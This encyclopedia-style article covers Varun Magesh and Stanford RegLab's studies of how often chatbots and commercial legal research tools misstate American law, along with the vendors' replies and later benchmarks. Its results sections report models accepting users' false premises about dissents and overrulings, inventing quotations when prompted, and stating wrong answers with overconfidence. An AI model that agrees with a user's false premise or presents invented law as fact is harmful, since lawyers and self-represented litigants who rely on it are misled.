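# Varun Magesh: Stanford researcher on the reliability of legal AI

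## Varun Magesh's role, colleagues and publications

Varun Magesh researches legal artificial intelligence (AI) and has worked as a research fellow at Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which brings data science to government agencies. He has co-written three main papers on how far lawyers and officials can rely on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured how often general chatbots get American case law wrong. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) did the same for research tools that publishers sell to lawyers. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which searches a whole legal code for every provision relevant to a question.

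The test of commercial tools drew the most notice. By January 2024, at least 41 of the 100 largest American law firms had begun to use some form of AI. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, had just released AI assistants. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, a hallucination being a false statement by an LLM. Neither company had published error rates, so firms had to test the products themselves. Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one without arriving at hard metrics, according to *AI on Trial* (2024), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Magesh and colleagues preregistered their test, filing their questions and plan publicly beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions to suit the result. They found that each tool hallucinated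 on between 17% and 33% of the questions.

### Magesh's post and the work of RegLab

Dated sources from January 2024 to June 2025 all list Magesh as a RegLab research fellow, the last documented post. The title appears in the author note to Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (January 11, 2024), in an HAI article of May 2024, and in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, a policy brief by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (June 18, 2025). The author notes name the degree programmes of Magesh's student co-authors but give no degree, field of study or earlier job for Magesh.

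RegLab starts from the view that government increasingly lacks the capacity to use current scientific methods. It works mostly through partnerships, in which an agency or nonprofit brings a problem and the lab builds and tests a method for it. Stanford Law School's *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab* lists engineers, data scientists, social scientists and legal experts on the team, and partners ranging from federal departments to cities.

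Stanford RegLab describes its larger projects in *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab)*. Its researchers developed ways to detect tax evasion and to measure whether audits fall unevenly on different demographic groups. The Internal Revenue Service then committed to overhaul its audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which about 31 million taxpayers claim. With the Department of Labor, the lab has been prototyping methods for running unemployment insurance, where the share of payments made on time fell from over 90% to just above 50% during the pandemic. It has also been developing partnerships with environmental agencies to spot water pollution, partly from satellite and aerial images. These are the lab's own accounts of its influence, and it reports a policy change only for the tax work.

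The partnership with San Francisco is the one that relates to Magesh's own papers. The city's municipal code and the resolutions of its Board of Supervisors contain nearly 16 million words, and the San Francisco City Attorney's Office, in *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*, describes searching them for outdated provisions as slow and expensive. RegLab loaded the text into STARA and searched for every report that the law requires city staff to write. City lawyers then asked each department which of those reports were still useful, and the City Attorney introduced legislation to delete or merge many of the rest. Surani and colleagues report in their brief that David Chiu, the City Attorney, thought the city would probably never have taken on the project without the tool.

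The lab has since taken this work much further. Ho and Hehmeyer report in *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (Stanford HAI, 2026) that by July 2026 its researchers had scanned 500 million words of state law for reporting requirements. They add that California was using the data to turn paper reports into digital dashboards where it could, and that New York's governor's office had acted by executive order. The last dated notice of Magesh's post is from a year earlier, so it is not safe to assume that Magesh took part.

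Stanford RegLab was already working on language models and law before January 2024. Its publication list includes CaseHOLD, a 2021 dataset of case holdings (the points of law that courts decide); the Pile of Law, a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text from 2022; and LegalBench, a 2023 benchmark for legal reasoning. Those projects supplied text and tests for models, while Magesh's papers are about the more practical question of what happens when somebody relies on a model's answer.

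### Collaborators and publications

Daniel E. Ho, a Stanford professor of law and political science, directs RegLab and co-wrote everything discussed here. Faiz Surani was a research fellow at the lab alongside Magesh in May 2024 and a data scientist by June 2025. Matthew Dahl was studying for a law degree and a doctorate in political science at Yale, and was a graduate affiliate of RegLab. Mirac Suzgun was studying for a law degree and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, and was a graduate fellow at the lab. Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor of linguistics and computer science, joined the group for the test of commercial tools.

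Surani and Manning were involved in the project before they were coauthors, since Dahl and colleagues thank both for discussions and feedback on the chatbot study. Manning advises several companies that work with LLMs, partly through the investment firm AIX Ventures. Magesh and colleagues disclose this in their paper but state that they have no conflicts of interest.

The publications, in order of first appearance, are these:

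| Work | Where and when it appeared | Magesh's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues, *Large Legal Fictions* | Preprint, January 2024; *Journal of Legal Analysis*, June 2024 | Second of four |
| Magesh and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?* | Preprint, May 2024; *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025 | First of six, with a note that Magesh and Surani contributed equally |
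| Surani and colleagues, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* | Stanford HAI policy brief, June 18, 2025 | Fourth of eight |
| Surani and colleagues, *What Is the Law?* | International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, June 2025 | Fourth of six |

In much of empirical science, the first author usually did the most work and the last author heads the lab. The four papers here seem to follow that convention, since none lists its authors alphabetically and Ho comes last on all of them. The order suggests that Magesh and Surani led the study of commercial tools together and that Dahl led the chatbot study. It also suggests that Surani led the work on statutes with Lindsey Gailmard, a postdoctoral scholar at RegLab who is listed as an equal contributor with Surani on the STARA paper.

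Author order does not show who wrote the test questions, graded the answers, wrote the code or drafted the text. A fourth author may have done months of work or rather little. The order can also vary between citations of the same paper. Stanford Law School's catalogue credits the STARA paper to Ho, Surani and colleagues (2025), *What Is the Law?*, moving Ho from last place to first.

The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) lists in its references a separate item by Surani, Dahl and Magesh, *Legal RAG hallucinations*, which appears to be the preregistration. If so, Magesh was one of three people named on the plan and its questions before the test began. This is slight further evidence of how the work was divided, and it fits the equal-contribution note.

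Magesh's individual opinions are harder to find. Ho and Suzgun were the guests on *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment*, a Stanford Law School podcast episode about the two hallucination papers. The views in the papers are best read as the joint views of their authors.

### Language models, invented cases and retrieval

Dahl and colleagues describe a language model as a function that maps text to text. It responds to a user's prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution, Pr[xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁], where x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are the tokens so far. Training on an enormous body of text sets those probabilities. A large language model (LLM) has billions of parameters and is trained on text that approaches the size of the internet.

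This procedure does not look up cases. Legal citations also have a very regular form. *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015), for instance, contains the names of two parties, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model trained on thousands of these can produce another in the correct form, whether or not any court decided such a case.

Making a model's answers less random does not eliminate hallucinations. Users can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, written τ. At τ = 0 the model should always give its most probable response, and as τ rises, less probable responses become more common. Dahl and colleagues ran their tests mostly at τ = 0, and the models still hallucinated. They also cite theoretical work by Kalai and Vempala, who showed that a model which gives every possible token some probability must hallucinate at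 least some of the time. That work does not establish how often models hallucinate on legal questions.

Dahl and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hallucination. A response can conflict with the prompt, as when a model misdescribes a judicial opinion it was asked to summarise. It can conflict with the training text. A model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* that correctly gave the real name of Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, would be hallucinating in this sense, because nothing in its training supports the answer. Or a response can conflict with the facts of the world, which in this field means misstating the law.

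Lawyers can sometimes accept the first two faults, but not a misstatement of binding law, which is the fault the 2024 study counts. An advocate may, for example, want a new analogy that appears nowhere in the training text. Magesh and colleagues later widened the definition to include a true statement of law with a citation that does not support it.

AI hallucinations in legal work became famous in May 2023, when a Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions over a brief written largely by ChatGPT. The judge found it full of "bogus judicial decisions", with made-up quotations and internal citations. The New York Times covered the story, and Chief Justice John Roberts raised hallucinations in the 2023 annual report on the federal judiciary. Similar incidents followed, but Stanford HAI pointed out in January 2024 that evidence of how common the problem was had been largely anecdotal. Such incidents reveal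 very little about the error rate because nobody counts the correct answers or the mistakes that went unnoticed.

The legal publishers' main answer was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the retrieval step, the system searches a collection of documents for those relevant to the question. It may match keywords or use embeddings, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that the system can compare them by meaning. In the generation step, the system passes the question and the retrieved documents to an LLM, which writes an answer from both.

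Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with a request for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's school desegregation case. An LLM alone has to answer "closed-book", using only what it retained from training. That is probably enough for a case as famous as *Brown*, but the training text may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, and the model can still return a year that sounds right. A RAG system first looks up the case name in a legal database and gives the LLM the retrieved record, which includes the date, so the LLM can answer "open-book".

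Finding the date of a named case is one of the easiest tasks for a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, because a single record contains the answer. Many legal questions are harder. The answer may be spread across several opinions, or it may be in a case that closely resembles many others but binds a different court. The search can then return the wrong document, or the LLM can misread the right one. The commercial tools in the 2025 study all used RAG, while the general chatbots in the 2024 study answered without retrieving documents.

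## An automated test of general chatbots on case law

The lawyer who filed citations to cases ChatGPT had invented in 2023 had shown that a chatbot could misstate the law. To measure how often this happens, Dahl and colleagues asked four general-purpose models more than 800,000 questions about real federal cases. On questions with checkable answers, the models were wrong between 58% and 88% of the time. Those models date from 2023, so these are not the error rates of today's chatbots.

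### The questions and the answer key

The researchers drew 5,000 published cases at random from each of the three levels of the federal judiciary: the district courts, where most cases begin; the courts of appeals, which review them; and the Supreme Court. They balanced the sample across years and, for the lower courts, across regions. They put each case's details into standard questions covering fourteen tasks.

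Four of the tasks require only the facts at the top of an opinion: whether the case exists, which court decided it, its citation, and who wrote the majority opinion. Another four require some knowledge of the opinion or its later history: whether the court affirmed or reversed, a quotation from the opinion, a case it cites, and the year the Supreme Court overruled it. The six hardest tasks cover the factual background, how the case reached the court, what happened afterwards, the core legal question, the central holding, and whether two Supreme Court precedents agree.

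Nine of these tasks have an answer key. Public databases record courts, authors and outcomes in tables, and Shepard's Citations, a service that tracks how later cases treat earlier ones, shows whether two precedents agree. The models had probably trained on the opinions themselves but not on these tables. For each question, the researchers took the model's single most probable answer (temperature zero) and compared it with the record. The estimated hallucination rate is the share of mismatches:

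π̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[response ≠ recorded answer]

Here N is the number of questions, and the bracketed term is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. A refusal to answer also scored 0, on the view that it cannot be a hallucination.

### Catching errors without an answer key

No table records what each case held in a form that a program can compare with a written answer, so for the other five tasks Dahl and colleagues asked each model the same question twice. They used 100 cases from each level of court and set the temperature to 1, which lets answers vary. GPT-4 then judged whether the two answers contradicted each other. If the court allowed a piece of evidence according to one answer and excluded it according to the other, at least one answer must be false. The researchers labelled some of the pairs by hand and found GPT-4 about as reliable as a person.

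This method misses any mistake that a model repeats. Suppose a model gives the holdings of ten cases, answering twice for each. Both answers are right for four cases, contradict each other for three, and give the same wrong holding for the other three. The method detects errors in three cases, but the model made errors in six.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports a later hand check of 300 of the study's answers about holdings against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The contradiction method had flagged 185 of these answers, but only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 unflagged answers were false. Liu and colleagues favoured unflagged answers when choosing the sample, so these proportions do not apply to the full dataset.

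Strictly, the method gives a lower bound on the share of questions where at least one of the two answers is false. The error rate for single answers can be lower than this bound. A model that states a holding correctly 70% of the time, and otherwise gives one fixed wrong answer, will contradict itself on 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though only 30% of its answers are false. In the hand-checked sample, the errors that the method missed far outweighed this effect.

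### Error rates by model, court and case

The January 2024 preprint covered three models. On the tasks with an answer key, Dahl and colleagues found hallucination rates of 69% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2 (the version with 13 billion parameters), with Google's PaLM 2 in between. The journal version, published in June, added a November 2023 release of GPT-4, which had a rate of 58%.

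Some later summaries give the range as 58% to 82%. Price (2024), in *New Findings*, quotes it from Stanford's announcement of the group's next study, and Legal Dive, a trade news site, attributes the 82% to ChatGPT. The highest figure in the paper is 88%, for Llama 2.

The comparison between OpenAI's two models is less reliable than it seems. The researchers asked most questions both with and without several worked examples in front. They report no substantial difference and discuss only the runs with examples. But a simple average of the published error rates on the answer-key tasks gives about 58% for GPT-4 and 69% for GPT-3.5 with examples, and 54% and 53% without. Requests for a quotation explain much of this difference. On those requests, GPT-3.5's error rate for lower-court cases rose from almost zero to 100% when examples were added, plausibly because the model declined to quote anything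 without examples and the examples prompted it to make up a quotation.

GPT-4's rates on some of the tasks show how much depended on the question and the court:

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | Not asked |
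| Which case does the opinion cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is the central holding? (contradictions only) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Across all tasks and models, errors were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts, although GPT-4's citation errors showed the reverse pattern. The questions explain part of this difference, because a citation to the *U.S. Reports* shows that the Supreme Court decided the case, while a district court case could have come from any of 94 courts. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would produce an error rate near 50%, and all four models came close to that when asked whether two precedents agree.

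Geography mattered less, and the pooled rates for the courts of appeals ran only from about 68% to 76%. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and on the First, Second and Third Circuits in the Northeast. They did worse on circuits in the middle of the country and worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Stanford HAI suggests that the training text contains more about courts that people cite and discuss more often. That would fit most of these results, but not the poor performance on the District of Columbia Circuit.

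The evidence on prominence is stronger. Dahl and colleagues measured the prominence of each Supreme Court case by its place in the network of citations between cases. Errors fell as prominence rose, and for every model but Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The models did best on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones. The models also credited a few justices with far too many opinions. Dahl and colleagues warn of a legal "monoculture", in which users keep receiving the same famous cases and judges and no longer see the rest of the law.

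### False premises, overconfidence and people without lawyers

People who are new to a legal problem often ask questions based on false premises. Dahl and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to such questions by asking about dissents that the named judge never wrote, and by asking in what year the Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled. They counted any answer that accepted the false premise as a hallucination.

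| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent, Supreme Court | 69% | 34% | 99% | 0% |
| Dissent, courts of appeals | 84% | 41% | 98% | 2% |
| Overruling, Supreme Court | 53% | 82% | 100% | 3% |

Llama 2's near-perfect score is misleading because the model often rejected the premise by denying that a real case or justice existed, and the scoring did not penalize this. GPT-4, the best model on the main test, accepted false claims of a dissent about twice as often as GPT-3.5. Sticking closely to the user's prompt involves a trade-off, since the model will repeat any errors in it.

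Users could allow for wrong answers if the models were less confident in them. To measure confidence, the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question and calculated the share that matched the model's main answer. If nine of ten match, confidence is 90%, and if only 70% of answers at that level are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and the models tended to be overconfident. PaLM 2's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, so LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* overstates the result when it reports that the study found no correlation between the two. The study also measured how consistently a model repeated its answer, not how sure it sounded.

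Dahl and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest for people who represent themselves in court. These people usually appear in lower courts, may start from a mistaken idea of the law and often cannot tell how far to trust an answer. They also have the most to gain from cheap legal help. The study inferred this risk from the error patterns and did not observe such litigants using a chatbot, but later evidence supports parts of the conclusion. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and report that the share from people without lawyers has risen every year. These litigants usually cannot search the commercial databases where a false citation is easiest to catch. The number exposed may be large. In November 2026, Stanford HAI publicised research by Ho that found signs of AI use in more than a third of that year's civil lawsuits in two California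 counties, excluding debt collection cases.

### How far the test resembles legal work

The 58% for GPT-4 is not the share of ordinary legal questions that it would have got wrong in 2023. Few lawyers would ask a chatbot who wrote an obscure district court opinion from the 1950s, because a legal database answers that at once, and a wrong answer would rarely affect a client. The random sample also gives obscure cases the same weight as landmark ones, whereas the cases that lawyers rely on are probably more prominent than average, and the models did better on prominent cases. Most of the errors were wrong details about real cases, so the 58% is not a rate of invented cases either.

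The models also answered without access to outside sources. When the preprint appeared, Legal Dive pointed out that the test covered bare models, not the legal applications companies build on them. The authors expected that access to a legal database would soon let models answer the questions that had an answer key, or at least mask their errors. Partly for that reason, they included tasks that no database could settle. They describe their subject as legal knowledge rather than legal reasoning, and a closed-book test is fair for that purpose. The results on holdings are the most relevant to legal practice, though they rest on 300 cases and the cruder scoring method.

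### General models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models invent far fewer cases, but the improvement has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests, modelled on real filings that contained false citations, to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only citations to nonexistent cases and citations that pair a case name with the wrong reference, so they exclude real cases that do not support the argument. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which leaves more to check.

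Studies outside the United States find a similar weakness. *Place Matters*, a 2025 study by Curran and colleagues, tested three general models on the same scenarios. According to LLRX, they hallucinated on 45% of questions set in Los Angeles, 55% in London and 61% in Sydney. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) found that leading models pass Indian law exams, but graders faulted how they cited authority in long answers.

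*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on web search. Practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions based on invented facts, each with a list of, on average, nine points that a correct answer must contain. One question is whether a haulage company can stop paying for leased trailers that broke down when the manufacturer has since gone bankrupt and will not honour the warranty. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered every question twice, once from memory and once with tools for searching the web and a free database of court opinions. An answer passed only if it contained every required point and, in the runs with tools, its cited sources also passed a check.

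Search tools raised the pass rate of the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 8.7% to 42.9%, and every model with the tools beat every model without them. An otherwise true answer fails if it leaves out one required statute, so not every failure is a hallucination. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% with the tools and 63.0% without them. But many failures were serious. Even with the tools, the models missed at least one of the most important points on 29.5% of questions. They did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities or conflicting ones.

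An AI model graded the answers. On a sample, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of individual points, slightly more often than the lawyers agreed with one another. Drozdov and colleagues did not report how lawyers scored on the same questions, so the test cannot show whether the models do better or worse than lawyers. In an October 2025 test by the same company, Vals AI, ChatGPT with web search scored 80% and lawyers scored 69%. The next section covers that test's results for commercial tools.

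Models have improved since the summer. On the November 5 leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes on 55.8% of questions, and three other models are within half a percentage point of it. Newer models are not always better. GPT-6 Astra scores 39.4%, slightly below the older GPT-5.5. Results also vary widely by field. The average pass rate across all models on the leaderboard is 48.8% in health law and 15.9% in family law, where even the best model passes on fewer than half the questions.

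## A hand-graded test of commercial legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers marketed their own AI assistants as the solution to chatbots that make up law. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, said that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 legal questions to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and grading every answer by hand. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, but when they gave a direct answer, two of them did hardly better than GPT-4.

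### The questions and the grading

The researchers registered their questions publicly on March 22, 2024. Eighty cover general research, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law or a bar exam problem about attempted arson. Seventy have answers that depend on place or time, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Twenty-two rest on a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for solar panels commits theft. The last 30 are about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

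Over the following month, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, GPT-4 and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides by the company's own lawyers. They tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes, from May 23 to 27. LexisNexis forbids automated access, so they pasted each question into the commercial tools by hand. GPT-4 had no database to search and was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The instruction probably raised its error rate somewhat, since a model that hedges less will guess more.

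Magesh and colleagues illustrate their grading with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which it does under *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

| Answer | Grade | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
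| There is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

A single false statement makes the whole answer incorrect, even if the statement is irrelevant to the question, but an answer that leaves out part of the law still counts as correct. In this study, "grounded" has a stricter meaning than in computer science, where it means faithful to whatever text the system retrieved. An answer that faithfully reports a case from the wrong state is therefore misgrounded.

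Three people graded the answers. A fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, then regraded a sample of 48 and put 41 of them (85.4%) in the same category. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The study's value of 0.77 implies a chance agreement of about 37%, and means the graders achieved roughly three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is good for legal judgments, but not good enough to make small differences between tools reliable.

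### Results with and without refusals

The last column below gives the share of answers that contained a hallucination, excluding incomplete answers, based on the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, direct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% (34 of 165) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% (66 of 151) |
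| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% (34 of 74) |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% (87 of 185) |

(The paper's text gives 19% and 62% for Practical Law, probably from an earlier round of grading.)

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Practical Law's rate was that low because it left most questions without a usable answer. When it did answer, it was wrong more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. A tool that refused every question would score 0%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to whether a lawyer should trust an answer the tool gives. In the paper's chart of direct answers, which is consistent with these figures, Lexis+ AI was significantly better than the other commercial tools, while Westlaw and Practical Law were not significantly better than GPT-4.

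With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five points either way for Lexis+ AI's 17% and six or seven for Westlaw's 33%. The researchers reworded 15 questions after registration, mostly to clarify that they concerned federal courts. Excluding those questions lowers every tool's rate by one to four points but does not change the overall findings.

### Why retrieval fails in law

Some errors began with a poor search. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case by a different judge. The search probably picked it because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the narrowest sense, that the case existed and the link worked.

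A retrieved case can also be good law and still mislead. Asked about the standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a different case that no court had overturned and that carried a positive symbol in LexisNexis's own citation checker. But *Reynolds* merely described the *Casey* test. A lawyer would have to open the case, read it and know about the later ruling to catch the mistake. (This answer came from a trial run, so it is not in the counts above.)

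In another answer, Westlaw's tool described a relevant case incorrectly. The answer stated that the court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing what the defendant had announced.

Magesh and colleagues found that the tools hallucinated for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A hallucination could have more than one cause. The researchers could not see which passages reached the model, so they inferred the causes by comparing each answer with the list of retrieved documents. The tools rarely hallucinated by agreeing with a user's false premise, a mistake older chatbots often made.

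Better search would therefore help LexisNexis more than Thomson Reuters. It would also help if a model reported when the search had failed, and later work suggests that many models do this badly. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave six language models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 items the right holding was missing, so the correct answer was "none of these". The models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly small, cheap models on a multiple-choice task, so the rates do not apply to Westlaw or Lexis, but those tools also risk using the closest available case when the right one is missing.

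### The missing Westlaw tool and the vendors' replies

The May 2024 version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, and LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) described this as a comparison of two different kinds of product. Dahn's "nearly zero" remark, which the study quoted, was about the Westlaw tool. Greg Lambert, a knowledge officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked that tool one of the study's example questions, why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, and it correctly answered that she did not.

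Daniel Ho replied that the team had asked Thomson Reuters for access three times without success. The company said that Practical Law was the wrong product for researching cases and statutes. It then opened the Westlaw tool to the researchers, who added its results on May 30. The critics were right that the first comparison was unfair, but the new results hardly helped Thomson Reuters. The Westlaw tool, the company's main product, answered twice as many questions as Practical Law but got a similar share of its answers wrong.

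Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask, and said the product's home page warned of occasional inaccuracies.

Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawSites that the researchers had never contacted the company and that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate. He also said that the advertised "hallucination-free" promise covered only linked citations, which a user can click and read, and that LexisNexis could not validate a citation without a link. Most readers would take "hallucination-free" to promise much more. LexisNexis nevertheless used the first version of the study in its marketing. Its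 *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's product.

### How well the objections hold up

Dahn's point about unusual questions is a fair criticism of the exact percentages. Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose and say that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what customers ask. The researchers wanted to know whether RAG had solved hallucination, as the advertising suggested, and a hard test suits that purpose.

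Unusual questions do not explain Westlaw's poor result. Without the false-premise and factual-recall questions, which are the least like ordinary research, its hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37% (56 of 150). On 20 requests to state a well-established legal rule, Westlaw hallucinated nine times, GPT-4 once and Lexis+ AI never. The researchers warn that results from groups this small are unreliable, but these questions seem ordinary. The treatment of refusals does not explain the gap from 90% either, since Westlaw would score only 67% even if every incomplete answer counted as a success. Thomson Reuters has not published its test data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining gap comes from easier questions in its tests and how much from more lenient grading.

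The definition of hallucination is harder to settle. Dahn's original remark was about made-up case names and statutes, and the researchers found outright fabrication only occasionally. A reader told that Westlaw "hallucinates" a third of the time may well wrongly assume that a third of its answers cite imaginary cases. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed using the word "errors" instead and asking how much harm they do. Magesh and colleagues answer that if only invented sources counted, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be hallucination-free. They also consider misleading citations potentially more dangerous than invented ones, because anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a later position paper,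 agrees with them and argues that what matters is whether the authority supports the claim in the relevant court and at the relevant date.

"Errors" would probably have been a better word for the headline. The choice of word doesn't change the substance of the finding, since a lawyer who misstates a real case to a judge is in trouble whatever the mistake is called. The researchers concede that some of these citations could still be useful, because an overruled case may lead a lawyer to the one that replaced it.

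Answer length explains part of the gap in error rates between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a mistake. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, its 21% error rate on direct answers would rise to 1 − 0.79^(350/219), or about 31%, at Westlaw's average length. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length accounts for a little under half of the difference. Length doesn't explain Practical Law's error rate, which was the highest of the three even though its answers were the shortest, averaging 175 words.

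The study's most serious limitation is now the age of the products it tested. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the product, and they had noticed answers changing even during the test. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Thomson Reuters' current CoCounsel (August 2025) came later still. The 17% and 33% are therefore historical figures and don't measure the error rates of today's products.

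### Public benchmarks and the cost of checking

Magesh and colleagues ask vendors for systematic access, details of their models and published test results. They also want professional bodies or other third parties with no stake in the result to provide the tests, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does for companies' facial recognition products. Thomson Reuters agreed that the field needs outside evaluation and offered to form a consortium, but it wanted benchmarks and definitions "established in partnership with those working in the industry". The disagreement is therefore about who controls the test, which matters given the earlier argument over the word "hallucination". The researchers released half of their questions and answers and withheld the rest so that future models cannot memorise the test.

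Lawyers must check that each citation supports the claim it is cited for. American professional rules require them to be competent and to supervise their assistants, and the researchers argue that lawyers can hardly meet these duties without knowing how often a tool fails. A vendor that oversells its tool's accuracy may be liable for false advertising.

Checking the tools' answers reduces the time they save. If a tool answers in five minutes a question that would otherwise take an hour, and cites eight cases that take six minutes each to check, the checking takes 48 minutes and the lawyer saves seven. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool, since a lawyer working without it would also have to read the cases. Magesh and colleagues accept that the products can be valuable as the first step of research, and that searching by meaning may be useful even to someone who ignores the written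 answer.

An experiment with 127 law students suggests that legal AI can save time. According to LLRX, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) found that students using Vincent AI, a RAG-based legal tool, worked much faster than students using no AI, with about the same rate of hallucinations. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The Stanford study did not test Vincent AI, and students in an experiment may check their work more carefully than busy lawyers do.

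### Commercial tools in 2025 and 2026

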